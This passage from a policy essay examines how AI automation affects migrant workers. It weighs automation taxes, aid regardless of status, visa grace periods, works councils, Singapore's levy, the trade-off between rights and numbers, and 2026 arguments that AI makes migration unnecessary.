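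The fourth view is that states owe priority to their own citizens. David Miller defends it in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016), arguing in part that citizens maintain shared institutions and support one another through them over a lifetime. But resident migrants also pay taxes, and a duty to help citizens first does not obviously permit a government to harm other people to benefit citizens. Goodin suggested in an earlier article that special duties to compatriots are a way of dividing up duties owed to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. If so, the priority weakens when the other state cannot protect its people. The Philippine government, for example, cannot tax what an American client saves by using AI.

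Miller thinks foreigners' interests count, but not equally. None of the four positions supports giving those interests zero weight, which is what an analyst does by leaving migrants out.

### Taxes on automation

A tax at rate *t* on the yearly cost of a machine changes the adoption rule, so that a firm automates only when

c × (1 + t) < n × w.

A tax on profits does not change a firm's decision to automate. If a firm earns 10 by keeping its workers and 12 by automating, a 25% profit tax leaves it with 7.5 if it keeps them and 9 if it automates, so it still automates. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves this result in general and contrasts the profit tax with a levy on each unit of automation, which does change the decision.

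Most economists who favour a robot tax want it to be small and temporary. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models a government that wants to help workers in routine jobs but can see only people's incomes, not their occupations. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, better-paid workers can cut their hours and collect the money too. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine and other jobs, which makes this less tempting and lets the government give routine workers more. The best rate in the model is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that, when the workers who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap have retired. The plan depends on the government keeping its word, because it will always be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever is doing routine work at the time.

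In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning use evidence on how robots changed Americans' pay at different wage levels. They recommend a tax of 1 to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022) in *Should we tax robots?*. The rate could fall as robots spread, because each additional robot may then add less to inequality.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a case for a tax on automation even if the government does not care about inequality, because firms deciding how fast to automate ignore that displaced workers need time to find other jobs and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. In a model fitted to the American economy, the best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. It lengthens the time automation takes to get halfway from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent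 of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also calculate temporary taxes to soften the effects of automating routine jobs.

Migrants who cannot claim unemployment benefits run out of money sooner than citizens, so Beraja and Zorzi's reasoning should apply more strongly to them. An automation tax also helps undocumented workers keep their jobs without requiring them to apply for anything. But the displaced workers in these models stay in the country and eventually find other work, and none of the models includes workers who lose their right to stay when they lose their jobs.

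Legislators can, however, restrict the revenue from an automation tax to citizens. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, shows that the results of such a tax depend on who receives the rebate and who owns the machines. In his model, the target level of automation depends on how much the policymaker values household consumption and the pay of exposed workers. A policymaker who ignored migrants' pay would choose a different tax from one who counted it.

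A bigger problem is that AI may be getting cheaper too fast for a small tax to matter. In the packing example, a 5% tax protects the migrants' jobs until the machine's yearly cost falls to about 49,500, instead of 52,000. That gives them almost another year of work if the cost drops by 5% a year, but less than four weeks if it halves every year. The studies draw on robots and older office technology, so the tax rates they recommend would probably do little to slow AI adoption.

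Higher rates would give firms more reason to avoid the tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites doubts about whether governments can define and administer robot taxes. Software is presumably harder to define than a robot arm, and the insurer could describe its testing system as an ordinary upgrade.

The case for taxing AI may still become stronger. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs. Migrants hold many of those manual jobs, so they would benefit if a tax kept office workers in office jobs.

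Governments may also need the revenue from automation for other spending. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, automation raises tax revenue by itself. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, are less optimistic about the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but deficits grow by nearly 1% of value added (a measure of the economy's size) if public services keep pace with demand. If governments hold services constant instead, deficits shrink by 1.5%. At current tax rates, then, governments would have to weigh support for displaced workers against spending on hospitals and schools, and workers without votes are badly placed to influence that choice.

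### Aid regardless of status

A government could pay displaced workers directly. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a wage supplement worth about $20,000 per person would help workers in automated occupations as much as their tax does. Workers without secure residence make up roughly 5% of the US workforce, so if AI displaced a million workers at random, about 50,000 of them would lack secure residence. Paying the other 950,000 would cost about $19 billion, and including these 50,000 would add about $1 billion.

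During the pandemic, New York State created a similar programme, the $2.1 billion Excluded Workers Fund. It was set up in 2021 for people who had lost income but could not get unemployment benefits, most of them undocumented. About 130,000 people received money, nearly all of them $15,600 before tax, and the fund ran out within about two months. The state easily found people to help, but it did not make the programme permanent.

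Applicants had to prove who they were, where they lived and that they had worked. Providing this information is riskier now that the federal tax agency has agreed to share some addresses with the immigration authorities. Carens proposes a "firewall", a rule that bars agencies from passing on information they collect while providing services or enforcing labour law. A state can impose this rule on its own staff but cannot stop a federal agency from demanding the records.

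Aid for residents also misses workers who have gone home. South Korea addresses this by requiring employers of many guest workers to pay into an insurance policy that funds the workers' severance pay. Since 2014, workers have generally been able to collect it only when they leave the country. The money reaches people whom most benefit systems miss, but workers between jobs in Korea cannot use it to pay rent.

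### More time and freedom to change jobs

For a skilled visa holder, time may be worth more than cash. In July 2024 Australia gave sponsored workers up to 180 days to find a new employer, up from 60, and let them take other work while they look. Holders of the EU's Blue Card, a permit for skilled workers, can be unemployed for three months, or six if they have held the card for at least two years. A software tester who needs 112 days to find a job would have enough time in Australia but not in the United States.

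Portable visas let migrants change employers without losing their right to stay. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang studied one such reform in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016). From 2011, migrants in the United Arab Emirates could move to another firm at the end of a contract without their old employer's permission. Pay rose by roughly 10% for migrants already in the country, and fewer of them left. But employers recruited fewer new migrants and paid them less, so people who had not yet arrived bore part of the loss.

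The American government instead proposes to abolish the 60-day period. A longer period would cost taxpayers very little, because visa holders can rarely claim benefits while they search. The main objection is that visa holders would compete with unemployed citizens for longer. The robot studies suggest that natives do somewhat better when displaced migrants leave, so the longer competition would hurt them.

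### Votes and works councils

Foreigners in Sweden gained more spending on schools and social services after they won the right to vote in municipal elections, but a town council cannot extend a visa or stop a firm from buying software. Extending the vote is also difficult. New York City adopted a law that would have let about 800,000 permanent residents and people with work permits vote in city elections, but the state's highest court struck it down in March 2025.

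Representation at work gives employees more direct influence over decisions that could displace them. Employees in Germany can elect works councils, and foreign employees vote on the same terms as German citizens. Management has to consult the council about new technology. If a change will eliminate many jobs, the council can usually insist on a "social plan", which normally includes severance pay.

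Evidence on a related institution, seats for workers on company boards, suggests that powers like these don't discourage investment, though employers may worry that they do. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that German firms with worker directors had, if anything, more capital than similar firms without them. So representation might get workers better terms without slowing automation. Among a firm's own employees, it helps recent migrants least, because severance pay usually rises with length of service. It does nothing for a supplier's staff abroad, and a firm that finds the council troublesome can move more work to such suppliers.

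### Duties towards contractors abroad

Workers at a foreign supplier depend mostly on the client company's goodwill. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* offer companies a method for assessing how an AI system will affect jobs, and offer recommendations for unions and policymakers. The guidelines are voluntary, and the organization's research in India, Africa and the United States found that workers rarely influence how employers introduce AI.

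Clients have occasionally paid workers they did not employ. In 2021, a factory in Thailand that had made underwear for Victoria's Secret closed without paying legally required severance. Victoria's Secret later financed an $8.3 million settlement for about 1,250 workers, or roughly $6,600 each. The company, whose name shoppers know, acted after a public campaign, without a court order. A similar campaign would probably be harder for data labellers in Nairobi, because few people know which firms buy their work.

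A law could require large companies to give notice when they end a contract because of AI. Suppose the insurer pays its Indian supplier $15 an hour and cuts 12,000 hours of work a year. Three months' notice would cost the insurer at most $45,000, and less if it used the testers' work during that time. That is too little to change the decision to automate in most cases. It would be harder to make sure the supplier passes the money on to its testers.

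### Singapore's levy on foreign workers

Singapore charges employers a monthly levy for many of their foreign workers and limits the share of such workers that a firm can employ. Since January 2024, the levy for a low-skilled migrant construction worker has been S$900 a month. A builder who pays such a worker S$1,000 a month therefore spends S$1,900 in total. Only with the levy is it worth buying a machine that costs S$1,500 a month for each worker it replaces.

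The levy has the opposite effect to an automation tax, partly by design, because the government wants firms to rely less on cheap labour. Its effect on productivity is hard to isolate, since Singapore also tightened its quotas and subsidized equipment in the same years it raised the levy. Employers are not allowed to deduct the levy from wages, but they can offer lower wages to begin with if enough migrants will still come.

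The state keeps the money, which at S$900 a month comes to S$10,800 a year from each of these jobs. Setting aside a tenth would give a worker whose job was later automated more than a month's wages for every year worked. Migrants would then share in the revenue from a policy that speeds up their replacement, but Singaporean voters have little reason to demand this.

### Rights and numbers

All these reforms face the objection that rights make migrants more expensive, so employers and governments will want fewer of them. Martin Ruhs, in *The Price of Rights* (2013), compared 104 labour migration programmes in 46 high- and middle-income countries. Programmes generally gave skilled migrants more rights, and countries that admitted more low-skilled migrants tended to give them fewer rights. The pattern was clearest for costly rights, such as access to welfare benefits. Ruhs concludes that rich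 countries should be able to restrict a few specific rights for a limited time if that persuades them to admit more migrants. He argues that these migrants often gain far more from the job than they lose from the restriction.

The comparison covers a single point in time, so it does not show that granting rights causes a country to admit fewer migrant workers. Gulf monarchies differ from Norway in many other ways. Sweden is an apparent exception, because from 2008 it let employers recruit workers at any skill level and gave those workers extensive rights. But employers had to match the pay in union agreements, which removed much of the reason to recruit low-skilled workers. The drop in recruitment after the Emirati reform is better evidence of the trade-off.

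If rights raise costs, they should also bring automation forward. Suppose that new rights make each migrant packer 5% more expensive. The firm would then automate when the machine costs 54,600 a year instead of 52,000. If machinery gets 5% cheaper every year, this happens about a year earlier. For software whose cost halves every year, it happens less than four weeks earlier. Modest rights therefore look affordable for the same reason that a small automation tax looks ineffective. Withholding rights from migrants to protect their jobs from AI would do them a lot of harm and delay automation very little.

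### The case for restricting migration because of AI

In 2026 several prominent figures argued that AI and robots will make most migrant labour unnecessary. Christopher Rufo, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote on X in September: "Accelerate robots, decelerate migration. Mutually reinforcing system." WCBM's *Here's How AI Could Help End Mass Migration* (2026) reproduces his posts. He blames lobbying by farms, hotels, builders and care companies for President Trump's failure to cut undocumented people off from bank accounts and payrolls. He argues that those industries would have less reason to lobby if robots could do work that now pays $15 to $20 an hour. Rufo expects migrants to lose the political voice they have through their employers' lobbying, and he welcomes that loss.

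Éric Zemmour, leader of the French far-right party Reconquête, made a similar case on 13 September. He told supporters that AI and robotics would settle the matter of "these so-called indispensable immigrants", as translated in *Far-right politician turns robots into an argument against immigration* (Europeans TODAY, 2026). He named taxi drivers, delivery workers, builders, market gardeners and care-home staff. *Immigration : Zemmour veut des robots pour remplacer les étrangers* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that he called for stopping and reversing migration, but gave no number of jobs and no timetable. He declared his candidacy for the French presidency four days later.

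Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, had reached much the same conclusion for a different reason. Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) reports that he predicted plenty of work for citizens, especially those trained in a trade. Rufo expects robots to take over migrants' jobs, while Karp seems to expect citizens to fill the jobs that remain. Karp makes an exception for migrants with very specialized skills.

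The practical replies focus on care work. Chauvin (2026), in *La folle proposition d'Éric Zemmour pour remplacer les travailleurs immigrés*, points out that French care homes often run deficits and that assistance robots cost tens of thousands of euros each. Washing and comforting frail people also takes dexterity and empathy that current robots lack. Japan, one of the countries Zemmour treats as a model, has tested care robots for years but still created a visa that brings in tens of thousands of foreign carers. Europeans TODAY adds that a machine may take over some of a carer's tasks without replacing the carer.

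Such objections are strong for 2026 but could weaken quickly. The same is true of economist Dean Baker's reply that AI has had almost no effect on employment so far. Baker also notes in *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!* (2026) that commentators fear running out of jobs and workers at the same time, and that these fears conflict.

A more lasting objection is that a ban is unnecessary if Rufo is right, because employers will stop recruiting migrants once robots do the work more cheaply. Restrictions make a difference only while employers still need people. Rufo could answer that a shortage of workers brings the machines sooner, and the example of the tomato harvester supports this. But growers who had no machine to buy produced less, and American farm workers' wages did not measurably rise whether or not a machine was available. Restrictions could also slow the development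 of the machines if they kept out researchers, since immigrants are an important source of innovators (Esche, 2026, *Michael Clemens on Immigration and Innovation*).

Other critics think Rufo and Zemmour have misidentified the threat to workers. Kendi (2026), in *Black and Brown People Are Not Coming to Replace You*, argues that the threat of replacement comes from unregulated AI. Some of Rufo's fellow conservatives agree about AI but remain hostile to migrants. Novak (2026), in *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'*, reports that Joe Allen, an ally of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, used "algorithmic immigrants" to describe the AI systems that companies are training to replace Americans.

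The case for restriction also depends on how much weight migrants' losses are given. Someone who would have earned three times as much abroad loses two-thirds of her potential income if the border closes, and neither Rufo nor Zemmour counts this loss. They could make a more principled case using Walzer's argument that a country that refuses to accept guest workers as members should do without them, since robots are one way to do that. But this argument only justifies not recruiting new workers. Walzer thinks those who already live in the country have a claim to become citizens, and Carens thinks their claim to stay grows stronger every year. Zemmour's plan to reverse migration would override both claims.
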